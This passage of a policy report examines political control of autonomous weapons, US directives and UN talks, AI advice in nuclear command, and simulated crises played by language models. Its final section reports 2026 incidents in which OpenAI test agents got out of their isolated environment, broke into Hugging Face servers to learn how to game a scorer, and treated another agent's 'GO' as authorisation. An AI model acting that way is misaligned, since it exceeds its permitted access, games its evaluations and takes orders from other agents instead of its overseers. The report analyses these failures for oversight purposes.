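A force that stops at level three may lose whatever it was protecting. If that is fifty cheap drones, the government can accept the loss and telephone the other side. But if it is the fleet the country needs to fight the war, the government will be tempted to raise or remove the limit. Built-in limits therefore work best for a country that can survive the first exchange, just as a survivable missile force allows leaders to wait before launching.

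Leaders also need to know what the limits are. In 1914 Bethmann did not know that his own army's plan required an attack on Liège within days. A minister today could similarly approve sending a squadron to sea without asking when its software would fire.

### When the radio link fails

The most practical argument for autonomous weapons is that they can keep operating when communications are jammed. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island because communications there may be impossible in a war.

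A drone that loses its link can be programmed to go home, as American bombers did if they received no further order. That is safe but gives an enemy with a good jammer an easy victory. The drone can also be programmed to continue its mission. If leaders have ordered it to attack invasion ships in a particular strait for the next hour, they have already decided whether, when and against whom to use force. They have given up only the ability to call it off, as they do when they launch a missile.

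Weapons that work under jamming may reduce the pressure to attack early, because a government that trusts them does not have to attack before the jamming starts. This argument is much stronger once an invasion has begun than during a crisis, because diplomats in a crisis may still reach an agreement, and a weapon that its owners can't recall could attack afterward.

### Evidence from recent wars

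Around 2020, in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, James Johnson called the debate about AI and escalation largely "theoretical and speculative", because nobody had seen these effects in a real crisis. There is now considerable evidence about drones, and it mostly supports Lin-Greenberg. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested and kept flying. That October an American F-16 shot down a Turkish drone in Syria, and the incident did not lead to fighting between the two allies. But when a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States retaliated for the deaths by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, even though the weapon that killed them had no crew.

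There is much less evidence on autonomy. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that any of them had killed someone on its own. In Ukraine, both sides have drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link, usually on a target a person has already picked. These weapons have been used in a war already under way, so their use provides little evidence about how a crisis might become a war. There is no publicly documented case of two autonomous forces driving each other into a larger conflict.

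The nearest test so far came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used large numbers of drones against each other. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in a single night. The drones gave each government a step between shelling the border and bombing air bases, but by 10 May both were still hitting air bases with missiles. People ordered each stage of the escalation, which took four days and ended that afternoon after a telephone call between two generals.

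## Rules on human control of autonomous weapons

People ordered each stage of the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, but no treaty required either government to leave those decisions to people. The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and governments have discussed international rules for more than a decade. Most of this work concerns operators and their commanders. It does less for political leaders, who are usually far from the weapon's controls and may learn of an attack only afterwards.

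### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase. In a Department of Defense account, one official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

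The directive allows autonomous weapons without requiring a human in the loop, and sets out how officials may approve them. In 2026, a Pentagon official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, but may be true in the looser sense that somebody decides to switch the weapon on.

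Human judgment can come well before an attack. A commander who checks that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea, then lets an autonomous weapon operate there for an hour, may exercise more judgment than a tired operator who approves every target on a screen.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the wording, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. American officials have long replied that no single level suits every weapon, since a ship's crew under missile attack has no time for the checks that a strike in a city needs. That is a fair point, but the department that applies the standard also decides what it means, so an outsider can hardly show that a weapon fails it.

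Other parts of the directive are more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. To illustrate the effect of such limits with invented numbers, suppose a drone meets one civilian vehicle per square kilometre per hour and mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a target. If it patrols 10 square kilometres for one hour, it meets 10 civilian vehicles, and the expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.01. If it patrols 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it meets 1,000, and the expected number is 1. The tighter limits reduce the expected number of mistaken attacks by a factor of 100 without anyone watching the drone, but it will also find fewer enemy vehicles.

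The relevant intentions here are those of commanders and operators. Political leaders influence the weapon's use mainly through the rules of engagement, which its users must follow.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The under secretaries are civilians appointed by the president, so these reviews are the directive's main contribution to political control.

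The reviewers check the weapon's limits, reliability and legality, the operators' training, and the danger to people who are not targets. They also check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does not behave as intended. None of the listed criteria concerns the weapon's effect on a crisis. Testers must consider what an enemy might do to defeat the weapon, but nobody has to consider how an enemy's automatic weapons would respond to it, or whether the exchange would escalate.

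Many weapons do not need this review at all.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers it |
| A missile that homes in on a particular group of ships that an operator has chosen | No |
| A crewed ship's automatic defences against incoming missiles, which an operator can stop | No |
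| The same defences on an uncrewed vessel | No |
| An automatic jammer that disrupts equipment and harms nobody | No |
| A cyber weapon that chooses its own targets | The directive does not apply |
| A mine | The directive does not apply |

The exceptions include the weapons most likely to escalate a conflict at machine speed. The directive leaves out cyber weapons, and it exempts non-lethal jamming and supervised close defence from the senior review. The two exemptions are reasonable, because nobody could approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, and jamming a radar does not kill anyone directly. But the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were supervising the kind of defence that the directive exempts.

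The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify. An uncrewed vessel is useful in a crisis because its owner can accept losing it. If it fires automatically to protect itself, it may destroy something that matters much more to the other side than the vessel does to its owner.

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. As with Wiesner's emergency release of the lock codes, the rule is easiest to set aside when a president most needs it.

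*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### How closely weapons projects follow the guidelines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of military AI projects in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials, each involved in a different project. Some of the projects identify targets. Six officials said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system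 once it was in use.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. But the 2023 directive relies on the Pentagon's wider plan for responsible AI, much of which has not been carried out. UA.News' *GAO* reports that 29 of the plan's 64 actions were unfinished in April 2026, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The unit that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon agreed it should deal with the shortage, but its officials did not expect to hire anyone.

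### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in June in a report carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future wars and the progress of America's rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

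The first of these changes would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Hawley's research on Patriot crews suggests that people in this supervisory role will often miss mistakes.

The document also warns that commanders must avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and that they remain responsible for what their forces attack and when. It says AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any.

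A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. The official did not explain which decisions are critical or make any promise about later years.

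Human approval also has limits. Early in the 2026 war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that American forces hit the school by mistake because reportedly outdated data labelled it a military facility. If so, whoever approved the strike relied on a wrong database entry and could have prevented the disaster only by checking it. Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg that more automation might help, because software could compare each target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

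The doctrine is unclassified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018. Legislators need to know that a plan exists if they want to question it before a war.

### A new policy in ninety days

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, although the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it had done with the targeting doctrine.

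The memorandum calls for military AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This would allow a weapon to attack without approval if someone could correct it afterwards, but correction is of little use if the first attack starts a war. The memorandum also requires the new directive to respect the chain of command. This requirement is closer to political control than anything in the 2023 definitions, but it does not specify how many decisions commanders may delegate to a machine.

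Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days was long enough. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new rules would prevent attacks on American troops. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident, so that other countries would restrict American access to their bases and airspace. He told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it "easier for you to go to war".

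Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the nine-country experiment on automation bias, was less worried. He had worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, and he trusted the armed forces to want weapons that work reliably. But even a perfectly reliable weapon may make war easier to start, which was Gallego's last point. Horowitz still wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

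The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapons keep records of how they chose their targets. In the draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

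Most of these provisions protect operator control, but two would do more for political leaders. The draft would put the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it by rewriting its own policy. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could show how the weapons behave before anybody has to rely on them in a crisis. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

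Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that innovation could make a new policy outdated in six months. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but the senior review and the register should still apply when the technology changes.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters through which the president and the defense secretary direct the armed forces. It would put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer.

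*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners intend to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for it in this year's defence bill as doubtful. The planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

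A single commander could strengthen political control. A president who wanted to know when a squadron's software would fire could ask one officer instead of several services, and could hold that officer responsible for the answer. But the mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers. An officer whose success depends on speed and quantity has less reason to tell a president that a weapon is not ready.

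### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set the limits on military AI. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. Anthropic, whose Claude models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including declaring it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court.

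Anthropic accepted military work. According to NOTUS, its AI model Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. On surveillance, the company was concerned that AI can combine scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of a person's life, which lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law.

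The Pentagon argued that the government, which answers to voters, should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that soldiers cannot depend on a tool that a company might restrict. The June memorandum made this general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or change it without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Later in June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a supplier to the classified networks.

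The Pentagon is right that a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a war, because that would give the supplier a veto over the president. A restriction written into a contract is less of a problem, because the government knows about it beforehand and can buy from another company. Such restrictions would become a serious problem if the few companies that make the best models all insisted on the same terms, since they would then be making military policy without having been elected.

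Anthropic's point about reliability also matters for political control, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target does not carry out political leaders' decisions. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law restricts little. The United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress. The memorandum forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, which does not address Anthropic's worry about lawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as "lip service".

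Congress is better placed than either party to set these limits, because it answers to voters and does not run the weapons. The Senate committee's draft would set some of them for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want a stricter standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment". They call it meaningful human control, a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. No treaty defines it. In most versions, the person responsible must understand how the weapon will behave where it is used, know enough about the situation to judge the attack, and be able to prevent or stop it. An operator who approves a target without time to look at it does not have meaningful control, even though a human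 is in the loop.

The standard need not make large operations impossible. The reported pace of the first day against Iran was one attack every 86 seconds, or about 1,000 in 24 hours. If each attack needed half an hour of one officer's attention, 1,000 attacks would take 500 hours of work. That would require about 21 officers on duty at any time, which a large military can provide. But no minister could examine a new attack every 86 seconds, so political leaders would still have to set general limits beforehand, even if operators controlled the attacks very well.

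Official wording varies less than the campaign suggests. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several versions. Britain's 2024 rules require "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". So even a government that accepts the stricter phrase, meaningful human control, may interpret it differently depending on the circumstances. The main difference between judgment and control is that a commander can exercise judgment once and then release the weapon, whereas control usually implies that somebody can still direct or stop it. A drone that continues its mission under jamming could meet the American standard of judgment but would fail a strict standard of control.

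### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states at the United Nations General Assembly supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The five votes against it came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Such a resolution puts political pressure on governments but does not bind them.

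The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its 128 member states take decisions by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement that all the others want. They hold a review conference every five years, most recently in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

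A group of government experts had prepared a text of "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations wanted states to spend one year turning it into a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them.

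The conference agreed to much less. It decided to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the decision left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down" and blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States.

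The outcome is a little better than the campaigners' reaction suggests, because states that opposed the October resolution have agreed to work on a text with a deadline. But a state that dislikes the text in 2028 can still refuse to make it binding.

### The argument over a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue first that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts them with a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee. If soldiers cannot foresee what a weapon will attack, they cannot be sure that it will spare civilians, and a court may struggle to hold anybody responsible if it does not. Supporters also want to act before armies build their plans around such weapons, as European armies built theirs around railways before 1914.

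The American government argues nearly the opposite about civilians. In the June memorandum, it presents AI as a way to carry out precise operations that reduce harm to them, and accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. American and Russian diplomats have argued for years that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. On this view, a new treaty would mostly restrain the countries that obey it.

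Both sides may be right about civilians, since a weapon can be more accurate than a frightened soldier in one setting and much worse in another. The stronger objection to a treaty is that nobody knows how to verify it. Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but whether a drone waits for approval or attacks on its own can depend on its software, which its owner could change after the inspectors left. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates would be somewhat easier to check from outside.

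A treaty could give leaders more time in a crisis if each side believed the other's weapons were waiting for human approval. A government that doubted this would still have reason to let its own weapons fire first. The treaty might do more outside a crisis, by obliging ministers to find out what their forces' weapons can do without their involvement.

The states that want a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate among themselves, without giving any state a veto. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines came about this way. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the convention because they feared a Russian attack and wanted to be able to use the mines again.

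## AI advice in decisions to use nuclear weapons

The Geneva talks cover conventional weapons. For nuclear weapons, several governments have already promised that a person will make the final decision, but software can still remove much of that person's choice beforehand. For example, a president might have six minutes to decide, with a screen showing a 94 per cent chance of an attack and a list of three responses. Software may have calculated that probability, discarded a sensor reading that did not fit, and cut the list from twenty responses to three. The president would not have time to check what the software had left out.

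Staff officers have long narrowed leaders' choices by leaving options out, as the Tsar's ministers discovered in 1914. A minister can question a general, who can usually explain what he left out, but the people who run a machine-learning system often cannot explain why it ranked one warning or option above another.

### From the sensor to the order

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The United States is now modernising its whole nuclear command network and could add AI to it at several points.

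AI software trained on many images could spot a faint missile plume sooner, or learn to ignore sunlit clouds like those that fooled Soviet satellites in 1983. However, engineers have no data from a real nuclear war, so they have to train the software on missile tests and simulations, and an enemy may attack in a way they did not simulate.

AI's ability to detect faint signals might also reveal submarines. In the ChinaTalk interview, the former State Department arms control expert Chris McGuire said he was "profoundly worried" that navies would be unable to hide such large vessels, perhaps within five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the White House under President Biden, did not think this was close, but said that even a 10 per cent rise in the risk to submarines could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. If McGuire is right, AI could take away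 far more of leaders' decision time than it adds, because faster warning might add a few minutes, while a president who could no longer rely on hidden submarines would lose the best reason to wait and see whether an alarm was false.

The next step is sorting the warnings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, thinks AI could make warning systems faster and better at working out how many missiles are coming, from where and towards what. But one program may end up reading every sensor, so a single error could cause false alarms from several sensors at once. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each sensor gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and two independent alarms meant a 91 per cent chance of a real attack. If AI cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000, two independent alarms mean a chance of more than 99 per cent. But if the same program reads both sensors,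 and one in ten of its false alarms comes from an error that affects both readings, the chance is only about 50 per cent, so the leader has weaker evidence than before AI was added.

A program that merges several reports into one clear picture may remove the clues that expose a mistake. In June 1980, for example, American officers became suspicious because their screens showed different information.

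AI could then help to draft the options. Vaddi suggested that it could show a president which targets no longer mattered to the political aim, or which ones other weapons had already destroyed. Staff could not keep track of all this by hand during a nuclear war, and knowing it might allow the president to order a smaller attack. But a program built to rank attacks may leave out waiting or telephoning the other government, because nobody listed them as attacks. The experiments on automation bias found that people are poor at noticing what a usually reliable computer leaves out.

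Finally, AI could help relay orders by finding a radio route that still works or detecting an intruder in the network. This would help a president who wanted to stop an attack as much as one who wanted to order it. Vaddi also described a more worrying possibility for the distant future, in which a president approves "option 1A" once and autonomous weapons then carry out every strike in it. No American nuclear weapon works like this today. With fewer people relaying the order, a president who changed their mind would have fewer chances to halt it, a weakness that Perimeter's command rockets shared.

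### The case for using AI

McGuire thinks AI must be used throughout nuclear command, and calls the slogan against using it there at all "profoundly wrong". He thinks only the decision to use nuclear weapons has to stay with the president.

AI could give a president much more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons during an attack. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes, officers need 12 minutes to detect and assess the attack, and crews need another 12 to receive an order and launch. That leaves the president six minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and assessment to seven minutes, the president has 11. Tired officers also make mistakes that software would not. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that AI could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when they matter most.

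He also warns that AI's limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) explains that it is hard to get the benefits without the risks because many of both come from the same technical features. For example, a program saves time by analysing data so that people do not have to, but this also means that nobody may notice its errors.

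The president would also get the five minutes saved in the example only if procedures reserved them for the president's decision. Commanders might instead use them to wait for another radar report, which would give the president better information but no more time to decide. Or the government might become so confident in its faster warning that it relied more heavily on launching its own missiles before the incoming ones hit.

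### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models handle a nuclear crisis. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

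Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without any ranking. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw the action but was not told that it was accidental.

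| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert, or higher | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical (battlefield) nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The paper has two separate results of 95 per cent, which press accounts tend to conflate. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. At least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical use, also in 95 per cent of games. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reported "nuclear blackmail or escalation" in 95 per cent of scenarios, which could refer to either result.

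Even the figure for tactical use may be too high. It seems to count every action at or above that level, including the threat of a strategic strike, which a model could make without firing anything. In one game, Claude's written reasoning described the threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule escalated it.

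Payne counted 268 nuclear threats and attacks with a visible response, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them. Eight of the models' 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose one, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when the scenario set a deadline, as it did in 12 of the 21 games. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling in those eight games would be about 3 per cent. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets" just before the deadline, which an accident turned into all-out war.

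This is reasonable evidence that something about those games changed the model's behaviour, but it may not have been the deadline itself. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Deaths did not count towards victory or defeat. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing the game well, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would advise if millions of lives were at stake.

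No people played the same games for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. But Vaddi said that some people also like to pretend to use nuclear weapons in wargames, and that the results depend on what the organisers want to test.

Most importantly for nuclear command, Payne's models played leaders rather than advisers, so nobody read their reasoning and decided whether to follow it. A president might reject an aggressive recommendation, or might accept it for lack of time to think of another, and the games cannot show which is more likely. They also cannot show how later models would behave. Payne expected newer models to replace the three he tested soon, and two of the three were among their makers' cheaper models.

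The deadline result is still useful to anyone who buys or tests such systems. Real nuclear warnings always come with a deadline, and an AI adviser that seems cautious when tested without one may recommend something very different when an official types that the president has six minutes to decide.

### What governments have promised

In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended limits on the use of AI in decisions to fire nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a public statement, and recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would hand such a decision to a machine. The United States nevertheless promised, in a minor addition to its long 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and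 France adopted versions of this promise the same year.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had worked towards this for about two years. Vaddi considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence, but would not call it an agreement.

In December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African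 Republic.

The three governments that made the 2022 promises rejected a resolution on the same subject. Pravda.Ru reports that nuclear-armed states objected to vague language that might restrict military development. A government that wants AI in its warning system could reasonably worry about how others would interpret "oversight" of the whole system. But the resolution came closer than the Biden-Xi statement to covering the advice that reaches a leader.

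On 19 October 2026, an Indian representative told the UN that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. At a UN conference later that year, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in both early warning and command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

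### What the promises leave open

The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could let software assess warnings, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend an attack, and still comply as long as a person gave the order. The American wording of 2022 is better because it also requires a human "in the loop" for actions "critical" to informing the decision. But it does not define which actions are critical, and an officer who approves an AI assessment without seeing the sensor data is arguably in the loop.

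McGuire accepts another gap. He expects that once nuclear weapons are launched, AI may make many decisions, possibly including some about further use, "but not the initial one". This is a large concession, because a president may most need control after a first limited strike, while there is still a chance to stop. The American wording does cover a decision to end nuclear use. Congress has also called for positive human action in carrying out nuclear decisions, which Vaddi thinks would apply to commanders as well as the president.

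Such promises are as hard to verify as a treaty on autonomous weapons would be. In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told War on the Rocks that the promise from China was a valuable first step but much work remained. They also said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as protecting command networks from cyberattack.

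The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published that September, is more urgent. It warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems without adequate safeguards, and calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These reviews check how a country's weapons, warning systems or command network could cause a nuclear launch by accident, by mistake or without authorization. Both accounts may be right. If the Pentagon is moving slowly, it can still set requirements before it buys the systems.

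### Turning the principle into safeguards

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards. Pravda.Ru describes technical proposals to physically separate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI and to require two people with mechanical keys for a launch. Intelligence data would reach command centres through "data diodes", which let information travel in only one direction, and human operators would handle it there.

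These measures would make it much harder for a faulty program or a hacker to send a launch order. They would do little to protect the president from bad advice, because a misleading assessment would pass through the data diode as easily as an accurate one.

AI advice would need different safeguards. A government could keep at least one warning channel that the AI does not process, so that a single AI error could not affect every report. It could require displays to show where the sensors disagree. It could also test each system with and without a deadline, and have presidents practice in exercises where the AI is wrong. None of these measures requires a treaty, and a government would benefit from them even if its rivals did nothing.

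Showing a president every option is less practical. If each takes 20 seconds to read, twenty options take nearly seven minutes, longer than the president in the first example has, so someone or something has to shorten the list. But a government can decide in peacetime that the list must always include certain options, such as waiting for the next radar report or calling the other side.

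## AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The safeguards proposed for nuclear command assume that officials will notice when an AI system goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took weeks to recognise what its own AI agents were doing. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had told them to.

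### The attack of 11–13 July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, and ran the agents on computers it believed were cut off from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

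Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer would mark their answers, so that they could fool it. They had misread the rules, and OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the findings, reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people in addition to the scorer.

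The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission, wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and went ahead. Instructing an agent to wait for authorisation is of little use if it accepts authorisation from another agent.

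### Who knew, and what they did

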